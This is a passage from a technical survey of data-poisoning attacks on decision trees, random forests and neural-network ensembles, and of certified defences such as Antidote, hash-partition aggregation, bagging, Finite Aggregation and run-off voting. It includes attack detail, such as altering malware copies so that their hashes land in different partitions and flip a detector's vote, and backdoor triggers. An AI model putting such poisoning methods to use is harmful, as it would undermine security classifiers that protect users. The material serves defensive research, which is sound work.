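Relabelling, the first of the two defences, compares each training sample with its nearest neighbours. If a large enough share of them have the same label, the sample gets that label too. The second defence trains between five and 40 forests on small subsets of the data, chosen by hash functions, and takes a vote among them. Averaged over both versions of the attack, each defence raised the poisoned forest's F1 score by 0.15 but left it 0.16 to 0.17 below its score on clean data. The score came close to a full recovery only on the breast cancer dataset, an easy one where a single split already gives an F1 of 0.95.

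Calzavara and colleagues tuned both defences to get the highest score, which a real defender might not manage. They also chose the flips against the undefended forest, but an attacker who knew about the defence could take it into account.

### Proofs for single trees

An attack can show that some number of poisoned samples is enough to change a prediction, but not that a smaller number would fail. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) present Antidote, a program that tries to prove that a given number would fail. They assume that an attacker has inserted up to n samples into the training set and that nobody knows which ones. A prediction is safe if it would stay the same whichever n or fewer samples were removed from the training set.

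The obvious way to check this is to retrain the tree on every reduced training set. For 13 samples, of which up to two may be poisoned, that means training 92 trees. For 1,000 samples, of which up to ten may be poisoned, it means training about 10²³.

Antidote grows the tree only once, but calculates with ranges instead of exact numbers. Drews and colleagues give the example of a leaf with seven white samples and two black ones, where the attacker may have inserted up to two of the nine. The true share of white is 5/7, or 71%, if the attacker inserted two white samples, and 100% if the attacker inserted both black ones. The share is at least 71% in every case, so the leaf's answer is "white" whatever the attacker did.

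In the same way, the program calculates the best and worst score each possible split could have, and keeps every split that could score best. It also follows only the path that the test input takes, so it doesn't have to represent the rest of the tree.

The ranges can include combinations that no actual training set would produce, so the ranges for two labels may overlap even when the prediction is safe. Antidote reaches no verdict when they overlap, but any proof it reports is valid.

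In their largest experiment, Drews and colleagues used 13,007 training images of ones and sevens. The trees had depth two, so they applied at most two tests to each image. For 38 out of 100 test images, the researchers proved that up to 64 inserted samples, about 0.5% of the training set, could not change the prediction. The trees classified 97.6% of test images correctly, so the proofs apply to a usable classifier. For one image of a seven, the proof holds for up to 192 inserted samples.

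Tree depth is the main obstacle to proving predictions safe. On a black-and-white version of the images, with 64 inserted samples, the more precise of Antidote's two methods took half a second on average at depth two, 32 seconds at depth three and over 15 minutes at depth four. On the original greyscale images, it finished no proof at depth three within the one-hour limit, even for a budget of 0.05%. The quicker method can handle deeper trees but proves fewer predictions safe. On the black-and-white images at depth three, it proved 15 of 100 predictions safe against 64 inserted samples, while the more precise method proved 52.

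The proof covers only the samples already in the collection. If no more than n of them are poisoned, the poisoning cannot have changed the answer, but n further samples added later might still change it.

*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extended the method to wrong labels and missing samples. Suppose a leaf has 45 malicious files and five benign ones and, for simplicity, that the splits stay the same. The leaf's majority remains "malicious" after correcting for up to five inserted, mislabelled or missing files. The share of malicious files would be at least 40/45 (89%) without the insertions, 40/50 (80%) with the labels corrected, and 45/55 (82%) with the missing files restored.

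To cover missing samples, the program has to consider every training set with at most five added samples of any kind, so the same proof covers an attacker who later adds that many. Meyer and colleagues can also restrict the changes to one group, such as files with a particular label, which narrows the ranges and makes the proofs easier.

An exact count of the samples needed would be more useful than a cautious estimate, but it is hard to compute even for simpler models. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier could fit the labels and give the answer the attacker wants. They proved that deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their program therefore calculates a lower and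 an upper bound. In one dataset of thousands of handwritten digits, changing two labels was enough to get a "0" classified as a "4".

A defender can also change how the tree learns. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (Vos, Vos and colleagues, 2023) uses differential privacy, which adds randomness to training to limit how much any one sample, including a poisoned one, can affect the result. Private trees tend to be less accurate as a result, and Vos and colleagues criticise earlier versions for losing a lot of accuracy while providing little privacy.

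Antidote and its extension check single trees, but one could in principle check the trees of a forest one at a time. If one could prove that 60 out of 100 trees keep their answer after any five label flips, the vote would be safe even if the other 40 trees all switched. Inserted samples are harder to handle, because they also change which samples the program draws for each tree. The trees of a default forest also usually grow much deeper than four levels, where Antidote already struggles.

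Alparslan overturned almost every correct prediction of a default forest by replacing one training sample, so no valid proof can show that those predictions are safe against one replacement. Such a proof would be more likely to succeed for a forest with larger leaves or smaller bootstrap samples.

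## Splitting the data by hash so that one sample reaches one base model

It is hard to prove much about a poisoned random forest because each poisoned sample enters about 63% of the trees. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids this problem by splitting the training data by hash into separate parts and training one base model on each. A poisoned sample then reaches only one base model and can change only one vote.

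Levine and Feizi used neural networks as base models, but decision trees or whole random forests would also work. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* that the guarantee needs no assumptions about the type of model or the distribution of the data.

### From the hash to the vote

Suppose the malware company wants an ensemble of 21 base models. It needs a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a whole number and always gives the same number for the same data. The company then proceeds as follows:

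1. It computes the hash of each training file, divides it by 21 and takes the remainder. A file with the hash 58,213 goes into part 1, because 58,213 = 2,772 × 21 + 1. The possible remainders run from 0 to 20, so there are 21 parts.
2. It trains one base model on each part.
3. When a new file arrives, all 21 models classify it, and the company counts the votes for each class.
4. The class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins. Here, "benign" is class 0 and "malicious" is class 1.

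A collection of 2,000 files would give each model about 95 files. To get parts of roughly equal size, the company needs a hash function whose values range far beyond 21 and leave each remainder about equally often when divided by 21. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the hash.

### The certificate

An attacker who inserts or deletes one file changes only the part to which the file's hash assigns it. The other 20 parts contain the same files as before, so training produces the same 20 models. With r insertions and deletions, at most r parts change, and therefore at most r votes.

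Let c be the winning class, with n(c) votes, and d any other class, with n(d) votes. The worst case for c is that all r changed models switch from c to d. Then c has n(c) − r votes and d has n(d) + r, so each poisoned file has narrowed the gap by two. Class c still wins if

n(c) − r ≥ n(d) + r + t(d),

where t(d) is 1 if d has a lower number than c, and would therefore win a tie, and 0 if it has a higher number. This has to hold for every class d, because the attacker may promote any of them. The largest r that satisfies it is

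r = ⌊(n(c) − max[n(d) + t(d)]) / 2⌋,

where the maximum is over all classes other than c and the outer brackets mean rounding down. The prediction is sure to survive r insertions and deletions, so its certificate, the number below which poisoning cannot change it, is r + 1. Papers on this method usually report r itself, and the figures below do the same.

Suppose the 21 models classify a file as malicious by 14 votes to 7. The margin is 7, and half of that, rounded down, is 3. Three poisoned files could reduce the vote to 11 to 10, and a fourth could reverse the result. A unanimous vote can withstand ten poisoned files, which could leave it at 11 to 10, but a single file could reverse a vote that starts at 11 to 10. No prediction can withstand more poisoned files than half the number of base models.

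A vote between two classes cannot tie when the number of models is odd. If the company used 20 models, a vote of 14 to 6 would become 10 to 10 if four models switched sides. Ties go to "benign", so a "benign" verdict by 14 to 6 survives four poisoned files, but a "malicious" verdict by the same vote survives only three.

The company has only the collection that customers may have poisoned, but it can still use the proof, which covers removing files as well as adding them. If the models trained on this collection vote 14 to 7, removing any three files would not change the answer. So if attackers inserted at most three files, the company got the same answer it would have got without them. It only has to count votes to know this, whereas Antidote needed long calculations even for one shallow tree.

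The proof also makes no assumption about what the inserted files contain. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that it therefore covers backdoors, provided that the trigger does not already mislead models trained on clean data. For a backdoor, the proof applies to the votes on the file containing the trigger.

### What the proof requires

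The part a file is assigned to must depend only on the file itself. Suppose the company instead assigned its files to the parts in rotation, with the first going to part 0, the second to part 1 and so on. An attacker who inserted one file at the front would push every later file into the next part, and all 21 models could change. Hashing prevents this because a file's hash does not depend on the other files or their order. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to data whose samples are connected, such as the nodes and links of a network. The assignment can use the sample itself and any data known to be clean, but no other sample that an attacker may have poisoned.

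Training has to be deterministic, so that the same part of the data always produces the same model. Most training programs use random numbers. Fixing the seed, the starting value of the random number generator, makes these repeatable. The order of the samples can also affect the result, so Levine and Feizi sorted each part before training. They gave each base model its own fixed seed, because a shared seed seemed to make the models err on the same inputs. In one of their experiments with handwritten digits, the ensemble was right on 93.9% of test images with separate seeds and on 91.6% with a shared one.

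A random forest can meet this condition too. An inserted file may change the draws for every tree in that forest, but the certificate already allows for the forest's vote to change.

The base models must not share anything else derived from untrusted data. Image classifiers usually rescale pixel values with constants calculated from the training images. Levine and Feizi noticed that an earlier implementation of their network calculated these constants from the entire training set, even when it trained on only a small part. A single poisoned image could have affected every model, so they calculated the constants separately for each part. The malware company would make the same mistake if it used all its customers' files to choose features or tune settings. It could safely use a separate collection that its own analysts put together.

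### An attacker who knows the hash function

The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the hash function and can choose which parts to poison, because it is calculated for the worst case, in which each poisoned sample lands in a different part and switches a vote away from the winning class. An attacker who puts 100 files into one part can change only one vote.

In Alparslan's attack on a default forest, one mislabelled copy of the target was almost always enough to succeed. If the company hashes the bytes of each file, exact copies all go to the same part and can change only one of the 21 votes. But a malware author could alter a few unused bytes until the hash sends the copy to a different part, while its features stay practically the same. Eleven such copies in 11 different parts, all labelled "benign", could turn a unanimous "malicious" vote into a "benign" one. This is consistent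 with the certificate, which covers only ten copies.

Keeping the hash function secret would not help much in this case. If each copy went to a random part, the attacker would need about 15 copies on average to reach 11 different parts, compared with 11 if the attacker could choose the parts.

With the pixel sum, changing one pixel's brightness by one step moves an image to the next part. Wang and Feizi complain that this simple choice has led researchers to believe that attackers can easily target a particular base model in any ensemble of this kind. They propose multiplying each pixel value by a random weight before adding, then taking the remainder after division by a large prime p. The probability that two different images have the same hash is then at most 1/p. This also makes it harder to steer an image to a chosen part, although the certificate does not depend on that difficulty.

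An attacker who changes an existing sample may also change its hash, which can move the sample from one base model's training data to another's and so change both models. Levine and Feizi therefore count each changed sample as a deletion plus an insertion. A vote of 14 to 7 survives three inserted samples but only one changed sample, because two changed samples can flip four votes. A unanimous vote of 21 to 0 survives five changed samples.

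The method is limited in what it can prove about large attacks. Khan and Abusaqer's smallest backdoor attack altered 400 of 8,000 training images, which counts as 800 insertions and deletions. To guarantee that even a unanimous vote survives this attack, the method would need at least 1,600 base models, each trained on about five images.

### When the attacker can only flip labels

If the attacker can change only the labels, the company can trust the files. Levine and Feizi designed a second version of their method for this case. It sorts the samples by their features and assigns them to the parts in turn, which is safe here because changing a label does not affect the order. This also makes the parts more equal in size than a hash function does.

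Each base model uses only the labels in its own part, but it can learn from all the samples with their labels removed. A flipped label still reaches only one model. The formula for r stays the same, but r now counts label flips, and each flip counts as one change instead of two.

Training every base model on the entire unlabelled dataset would take too long. Levine and Feizi instead had one neural network learn features from all the unlabelled images. For the digits, it learned them by predicting how far each image had been rotated. They then trained each base model on these features, using its own small set of labels.

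This version would suit the company if it suspected someone of tampering with its analysts' labels. It gives no guarantee against customers who submit poisoned files, because an inserted file would shift the sorted order and its features would enter the unlabelled data that all the base models share.

### Results on images

Levine and Feizi tested both versions on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and on GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The table gives each ensemble's accuracy on clean data and the attack size at which its certified accuracy is 50%.

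| Dataset (training images) | Parts | Clean accuracy | Insertions or deletions survived by half the test images | Clean accuracy, label version | Label flips survived by half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
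| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |
| GTSRB (39,209) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 97.1% | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 96.8% | 50 |
| GTSRB | 400 | not reported | not reported | 95.8% | 176 |

The results for insertions and deletions are good only on MNIST, the easiest of the three datasets. Even there, 509 images are less than 1% of the training set, and on CIFAR-10, nine images are about 0.02%. With 1,000 parts, the CIFAR-10 ensemble classified fewer than half of the test images correctly even without an attack, so its certified accuracy could not reach 50% at any attack size.

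Using more parts allows larger certificates but leaves each base model with less data. On MNIST with 3,000 parts, each model had about 20 training images and was right only about half the time. The majority vote was still 93.4% accurate, partly because wrong votes can be split among nine digits. On CIFAR-10, the base models' average accuracy fell from 56% with 50 parts to 23% with 1,000, and voting did not make up for the loss.

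Training so many models takes fairly little compute. Each of the 1,200 MNIST models took about 20 seconds on one graphics processor, or less than seven hours in total.

In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) reran the method as a baseline for a version with overlapping parts, and reported certified accuracy at more attack sizes. On MNIST with 1,200 parts, certified accuracy was 94% against 50 insertions or deletions, 86% against 200 and 62% against 400. On CIFAR-10, the best number of parts depended on the size of the attack. Against 10 poisoned images, certified accuracy was 46% with 50 parts and 44% with 250. Against 20, it was 19% with 50 parts and 34% with 250.

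Splitting the data can greatly reduce accuracy on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi split a shrunken version of ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, into up to 16 parts. A single network classified 52.5% of test images correctly, an ensemble with three parts 35.9%, and one with 16 parts 18.3%.

The label-flipping version did much better on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs because its base models could learn from every image. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, each model had only 50 labels but was right 76% of the time, compared with 23% for models that saw only the images in their own part. By the same measure as before, the label-flipping version reached 392 flips on CIFAR-10, compared with 175 for the best earlier method with a certificate against label flips.

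Levine and Feizi tested the extreme case of this version on the MNIST ones and sevens, with 13,007 parts of one label each. They first sorted all the images into two clusters without using the labels. Each base model then assigned the digit of its one labelled image to every image in the same cluster, and the other digit to the rest. The ensemble classified 95.5% of test images correctly, and each of these predictions survives 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the training set, which corresponds to a vote of 12,456 to 551. The result depends on the two digits separating so well that labels are needed only to identify which cluster is which digit.

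### Beyond the certificate

If a certified prediction is wrong, adding correctly labelled examples within the certified limit won't fix it. Suppose all 21 of the company's models classify a file containing a new kind of malware as benign. Ten insertions cannot change the vote, so the ensemble would still get that file wrong if the company added ten correctly labelled examples.

A prediction without a certificate may still be correct under attack, because the proof assumes that one poisoned sample can switch any base model to whichever class the attacker prefers. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the "unit-cost assumption" and note that it can underestimate how much poisoning a prediction withstands.

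Wang and Feizi measured this with a backdoor on the shrunken ImageNet. They put a black square in the middle of some training images, changed their labels to one target class and then put the square on every test image. With 32 altered training images, a single network assigned 70% of the test images to the target class, while an ensemble with 16 parts assigned 23%, even though a guarantee for such an ensemble can cover at most eight insertions or deletions, or four altered images. Each part held two altered images on average, probably too few for most of the networks to learn the trigger. The ensemble assigned 84% of the test images to the target class with 128 altered images and 97% with 384, almost the same as the single network.

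If the company knew how many flipped labels each base model could withstand, it could guarantee the prediction against more flips. Suppose again that the vote is 14 to 7, and that switching any of the 14 models takes at least five flips. The attacker has to switch four models, which takes at least 20 flips, so the prediction survives 19 flips instead of three.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, did this for a type of neural network simple enough to analyse. With one choice of settings on CIFAR-10, half of the correct predictions survived 219 label flips when the data was split into ten parts, and 173 when it was split into 1,000. With ten parts, the ordinary formula can never certify more than five flips. In several of their experiments, a single model trained on all the data had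 higher certified accuracy than the ensemble, so they question whether splitting the data always adds robustness. Their main results are for networks with infinitely wide layers and settings that limit the effect of each label, so they may not apply to other models.

They probably don't carry over to forests with default settings. Alparslan's results suggest that when the attacker knows the target, the assumption that one poisoned sample can change a tree's vote is close to the truth. Forests with larger leaves might withstand more poisoned samples than the certificate guarantees.

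Certified accuracy is also cautious because it treats each test sample as if the attacker could spend the whole poisoning budget on that sample alone. Wang and colleagues give the example of two test samples and a budget that can change either prediction, but not both. Certified accuracy is then 0%, although the attacker can't push the actual accuracy below 50%. For a single poisoned image on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, they found a certified accuracy of 67.9%, while no choice of that image could lower accuracy on the whole test set below 68.8%. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives a way to calculate this minimum accuracy on the whole test set for larger budgets that the attacker has to share among all the test samples. The company would want that figure if it feared a general loss of accuracy, but against an attacker targeting one file it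 would still need the certificate for that file.

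## Random subsamples, overlapping parts and a second round of voting

The certificate for a hash split assumes the worst case, so predictions often withstand more poison than it guarantees. Other methods are meant to guarantee robustness to more poison with the same amount of data per model, either by training several models on the same sample or by using more information from the vote.

### Small random subsamples

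A random forest could have a certificate of its own if each tree drew far fewer samples. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Jinyuan Jia, Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong, proves this for bagging with any kind of base model. Suppose an attacker changes r of the n training samples, and each model makes k draws. As in a forest's bootstrap, a model's draws miss all the changed samples with probability

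q = (1 − r/n)^k.

Models trained on untouched subsamples vote as before. In the worst case, all the others used to vote for the winning class and now vote for the runner-up. The winner then loses a share 1 − q of the vote and the runner-up gains as much. If their shares on clean data are p₁ and p₂, the prediction is safe as long as

p₁ − p₂ > 2(1 − q).

Suppose the malware company has 2,000 files, and 90% of the trees call a certain file malicious. The lead is 80 percentage points, so q has to stay above 60%. In a standard forest, each tree makes 2,000 draws, and a single changed file brings q down to 37%, so even a unanimous vote would have no guarantee. If each tree makes only 20 draws, q is still 60.3% after 50 changed files, and the prediction survives. This assumes the vote stays at 90%, which is optimistic because a tree grown from 20 files is a poor classifier. In Jia and colleagues'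 experiments on images, larger subsamples gave higher accuracy on clean data, but certified accuracy fell faster as the attack grew.

The bound is a little better if the attacker can only insert samples. The draws are random, so inserted files reach the same share of the trees that vote "benign" as of those that vote "malicious". The condition becomes p₁ − p₂ > (1 + r/n)^k − 1, and the same prediction holds with up to 59 inserted files.

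This analysis assumes a vote over every subsample that the program could draw, which would require training too many models. Jia and colleagues instead train 1,000 models and estimate the vote shares from them. They calculate a cautious lower limit for the winner's share and an upper limit for the runner-up's, and put these into the formula. If the two limits overlap, the ensemble abstains. Because the vote shares are estimates, the certificate is probabilistic. With their settings, there is at most a 0.1% chance that at least one certificate in a test set of 10,000 images is wrong.

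These limits depend a good deal on the number of models. Suppose each model draws 95 of the company's files, about as many as in one part of a 21-way hash split, and the vote on some file is unanimous. At 99.9% confidence, 21 models can guarantee the prediction against four changed files, and 1,000 models can guarantee it against 14. The hash split guarantees it with certainty against five changed files, using only 21 models.

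Another drawback, Wang and colleagues point out, is that the 0.1% applies to a test set of fixed size, so the risk of a wrong certificate adds up in a service that keeps classifying new inputs, such as a malware detector. But bagging does not need deterministic training, because the vote shares can account for any randomness in the base models.

On MNIST, bagging with subsamples of 100 images had a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 poisoned images, whether the attacker changed, deleted or inserted them. A hash split with 1,200 parts had 86% against 100 changed images, each of which counts as one deletion and one insertion. The comparison is rough because the networks differed. On CIFAR-10, hash splits did better against insertions. Wang and colleagues put bagging's certified accuracy below 40% against ten inserted images and below 25% against 20, compared with 46% and 34% for hash splits.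 They suggest that bagging did worse partly because its vote has to be estimated. Jia and colleagues improved their own CIFAR-10 results significantly by starting from a network already trained on other images, but this is safe only if nobody poisoned that network.

### When the attacker knows the draws

In a trained ensemble, the subsamples are fixed, and some training samples are in more of them than others. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) asked what an attacker could do by knowing which samples these are. They point out that no prediction can be guaranteed once the attacker has enough samples to reach more than half of the models.

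An attacker can sometimes reach a majority of the models by poisoning very few samples. One experiment used Bank, a two-class table of 35,211 training samples, and trained 20 models on random subsamples of 5% each. A sample is in one subsample on average, but by chance about ten samples are in six or more. Two of these can be enough to reach 11 of the 20 models. Certified accuracy with random subsamples was 36% against one poisoned sample and zero against two. On Electricity, another two-class table, it fell from 74% to zero.

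The proposed remedy, hash bagging, replaces the random draws with hash functions. One hash function splits the data into 20 parts. A defender who wants more than 20 models splits the same data again with a second hash function, so each sample is in exactly one part of each split. With 20 models, hash bagging is a single hash split. On Bank, this raised certified accuracy to 78% against a budget of one and 75% against a budget of two. Accuracy without an attack was about the same as with random subsamples.

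### Overlapping parts

Chen and colleagues found that certified robustness was highest when each sample went to exactly one model and fell slightly when they added overlapping models. But overlap can increase certified robustness if the proof accounts for which models share which samples, as in Wang and colleagues' method, Finite Aggregation.

Suppose the company would otherwise use 21 parts. Instead, it hashes its files into 42 smaller parts of about 48 files each and trains 42 models, each on two of those parts. Each model still gets about 95 files. Each file goes to two models instead of one, but two votes out of 42 is the same share as one out of 21. A second hash function decides which parts go to which models, and it must give each model the same number of parts.

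The benefit of overlap comes from models that share a small part of the data but vote differently. In a hash split, the attacker can put a poisoned file where it reaches one model that voted for the winner, and the lead falls by two votes out of 21. In the overlapping version, the file reaches two models. If one of them already votes for the class the attacker wants, only the other vote can switch, and the lead falls by two votes out of 42, half as large a share.

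In general, let w be the share of a small part's models that vote for the winner, and l the share that vote for the class the attacker wants. Measured in votes out of 21, a poisoned file in that small part can reduce the lead by at most

1 + w − l.

This value is 2 only if all the models that use the part vote for the winner, and less otherwise. To find how many poisoned files a prediction survives, one calculates the value for every small part and adds the values from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds the lead.

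In the vote of 14 to 7, a hash split guarantees the prediction against three inserted files. If each small part goes to many models, and those models split two to one like the whole ensemble, each poisoned file reduces the lead by at most 1 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 4/3 of a vote. Five files then reduce the lead of seven by at most 6.7 votes, so the prediction holds. In practice, some parts have a larger share of models on the winner's side, and the attacker would pick those, so the real number is between three and five. Sharing parts this way doesn't improve the guarantee for a unanimous vote, because no models disagree.

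Finite Aggregation comes closer to random subsampling as each small part goes to more models. If each part went to infinitely many models, every sample would be in a fixed share of the subsets, independently of the other samples. Finite Aggregation approximates that infinite ensemble with a fixed set of models, so its certificates hold with certainty.

The measured gains are modest. In the CIFAR-10 test, each small part went to 32 models, and each model got as much data as in a 50-way split. Certified accuracy against ten insertions or deletions rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, and about 38% of the test images got a larger certificate, mostly by a single sample. On MNIST, with as much data per model as in a 1,200-way split, 58% of the images got a larger certificate, by 18 samples on average. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed.

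Sending each small part to 32 models means training 32 times as many models, which comes to 38,400 networks on MNIST. Each of them also has to classify every new image.

### A run-off between the two leading classes

With ten classes, many base models vote for neither the winner nor the runner-up, and a majority vote ignores how they scored those two. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses those scores by adding a second round. The first round is an ordinary vote that selects the two leading classes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scored higher, even if it voted for a third class in the first.

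Suppose 21 networks classify a handwritten digit. Eight vote for "1", six for "7", four for "9" and three for "4", and the lower digit wins a tie. In a plain vote, "1" still wins after one poisoned sample, which could at worst produce a tie with "7" at seven votes each, but two poisoned samples could defeat it. In the run-off between "1" and "7", the seven networks that chose "9" or "4" vote for whichever of the two they score higher. If six of them favour "1", it wins the second round by 14 votes to 7, and that result survives three poisoned samples.

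The final prediction withstands only two poisoned samples, because the attacker can also interfere with the first round. Three poisoned samples could move three votes from "1" to "9". That leaves "1" with five votes, behind "7" with six and "9" with seven, and keeps it out of the run-off. If "9" would be a stronger opponent for "1" than "7", an attacker could also take votes away from "7" so that "9" reaches the second round instead. Rezaei and colleagues calculate how many poisoned samples each attack needs and use the smallest number. In the example, we assume that "1" would clearly beat every other digit in the run-off, so keeping it out of the run-off takes the fewest poisoned samples.

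The run-off needs no extra training because it only uses more information from the existing models. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, it raised certified accuracy against 20 insertions or deletions from 34.0% to 37.9%, while Finite Aggregation with 16 models per small part reached 37.6%. On one graphics processor, training took about three hours for the run-off and 47 hours for Finite Aggregation.

The gains were largest against large attacks. The run-off sometimes did slightly worse than a plain vote against small ones, because a network's ranking of two classes below its top prediction is less reliable than the top prediction itself. For example, certified accuracy on the traffic signs with 100 parts fell by 0.07 points against five poisoned images.

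The run-off adds nothing when there are only two classes, such as the malware company's "malicious" and "benign". Both classes always reach the second round, and each model gives its higher score to the class it has already voted for. The second count is therefore the same as the first, and the certificate doesn't change.

The type of base model also matters, because a random forest's class probabilities could serve as scores, but a single fully grown tree gives the same score to any two classes it did not predict.

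### Attacking many predictions at once

An attacker who wants to cause errors in general has to split the poisoning budget across many predictions, and the models that matter for one test sample may not matter for another.

Suppose five models classify three files and label each one "malicious" by three votes to two. The majority consists of models 1, 2 and 3 for the first file, models 3, 4 and 5 for the second, and models 1, 2 and 4 for the third. One poisoned sample can change any one of these predictions, so none is guaranteed individually. But no single model is in all three majorities, so at least one file keeps its label whichever model the attacker poisons.

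Chen and colleagues turned this into an optimisation problem. For a hash split, the attacker can poison as many models as the budget allows, and a solver looks for the set of models that would change the most predictions. The number of predictions left unchanged is the collective certificate, which guarantees how many predictions survive but doesn't identify them.

An attacker with a budget of five has only 15,504 choices against 20 models, but one with a budget of 12 has about 121 billion against 50 models, and the problem is NP-hard in general. Chen and colleagues therefore also split the test set into groups and solved each group separately. This assumes the attacker has the full budget for every group, so the result is cautious but still valid.

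On the two tables with two classes, the solver found the exact answer within 100 seconds. The budgets count each changed sample twice.

| Dataset, 20 models | Budget | Certified accuracy, one prediction at a time | Certified accuracy, all predictions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 | 77.9% | 78.3% |
| Bank | 3 | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| Bank | 5 | 38.2% | 38.8% |
| Electricity | 1 | 76.8% | 77.0% |
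| Electricity | 3 | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Electricity | 5 | 73.6% | 74.6% |

The differences are small. On Bank, the number of predictions that a single poisoned sample might change fell by 30%, from 401 out of 10,000 to 282, but with a budget of five samples it fell by only 5%. Chen and colleagues explain that the number of possible attacks grows rapidly with the budget, so the attacker is likely to find one that changes most of the vulnerable predictions at once. The dataset mattered much more than the method of counting. The models presumably agreed far more often on Electricity, which left larger margins.

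On CIFAR-10 with 50 models and a budget of five, the grouped version of the collective certificate raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 61.5%. The attempt to solve the whole test set at once did worse because it ran out of time before finding a good bound.

### The best published figures

Rezaei and colleagues also tried a simpler way to use extra computing power. They kept the hash split's separate parts but trained several networks on each, with different random seeds, and averaged their scores to get that part's vote. A poisoned sample still affects only one vote. The table gives certified accuracy for this and the other methods against insertions and deletions. In each column, every network trains on the same share of the data, which is 1/1,200 for MNIST, 1/250 for CIFAR-10 and 1/100 for the traffic signs in GTSRB.

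| Method | Networks to train | MNIST, 300 poisoned | CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned | GTSRB, 20 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash split | 1× | 77.1% | 34.0% | 22.8% |
| Hash split with run-off | 1× | 79.4% | 37.9% | 26.9% |
| Finite Aggregation | 16× | 78.9% | 37.6% | 26.0% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 16× | 80.3% | 40.7% | 28.9% |
| 16 networks per part | 16× | 80.2% | 36.4% | 27.5% |
| 16 networks per part with run-off | 16× | 81.8% | 39.5% | 30.6% |

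The best results come from combining the run-off with extra networks, but the better way to use those networks depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement comes from the run-off, which takes almost no extra computation.

The paper's headline gain of 27 percentage points is much larger, but it comes from one experiment. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and 32 networks per part, certified accuracy against 20 poisoned images was 47.6%, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation. The run-off contributed only 0.7 points of this, since the 32 networks per part had already reached 47.0% without it. With 16 networks per part the figure was 26.0%, and it is hard to see why doubling the number helped so much. On the traffic signs with 50 parts, the same doubling added 0.3 points, so it would be unwise to expect such large gains elsewhere.

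These appear to be the best published figures against an attacker who can insert and delete any samples. In April 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still described hash splits, Finite Aggregation and the run-off as the state of the art for general poisoning. Their own method improves only on certificates against label flips. Its last step finds the set of models that the attacker can switch with the fewest label flips. This is a version of the knapsack problem, and its running time grows only with the square of the number of models.

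Other work has extended the guarantees to more kinds of data and attack. Gosch and colleagues applied the hash split to graphs by assigning each link or label to exactly one part. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) propose *BagFlip*, a certified defence that covers backdoors. They argue that earlier general-purpose methods either could not handle backdoors or gave weak certificates.

The main obstacle to using any of these methods is still the number of models and the amount of data they need. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that a defender may have to store thousands of models, run all of them for each prediction, and collect thousands of times more data than a single classifier needs. It instead calculates how far poison could shift the training of one model, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues find that such bounds become too loose to be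 useful after a few training steps, especially with many classes.

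## Small hash-based ensembles of random forests

Small ensembles are an option for companies that cannot train thousands of models. *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, by Marco Anisetti and five colleagues, tests hash-based ensembles of 3 to 21 base models, each of which is a complete random forest. The paper appeared in 2023 in an IEEE journal on sustainable computing, and one of its aims was to limit the amount of computation needed.

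Anisetti and colleagues present their method as the first defence of random forests that changes the model instead of cleaning the data. Of the nine earlier studies of poisoned forests that they list, only two propose a defence, and both work by correcting suspicious labels. Anisetti and colleagues thought the assumptions differed too much for a meaningful comparison, so their experiments compare the ensembles only with an undefended forest.

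### From the hash to the forests

The program joins a sample's feature values, but not its label, into one string. In the paper's example, the values 0, 10, 15, 0 and 1 become "0101501". The program then hashes this string with the MD5 hash function to assign the sample to one of N groups, where N is the number of forests.

Levine and Feizi's method would now train one model on each group. Anisetti and colleagues add a step that deals each group's samples out to all N forests in turn. Each forest gets an equal share of every group, and no two forests share a sample. With 21 forests and 11,607 training samples, a group has about 553 samples, and each forest gets about 26 of them.

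The extra step is meant to make the training sets equally large and more diverse. MD5 already distributes samples almost randomly, so without this step the sets would have 553 samples, give or take about 23. In the smallest dataset they would have 41, give or take 6, so the step evens out the sizes a little more there. It probably doesn't add much diversity, since each group is already close to a random selection of the data.

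The experiments use MD5 as a worst case because it is outdated. Cryptographers abandoned it because attackers can construct two different inputs with the same hash. But the attacker in these experiments picks samples at random and ignores the hash, so a stronger hash function would probably have given the same results.

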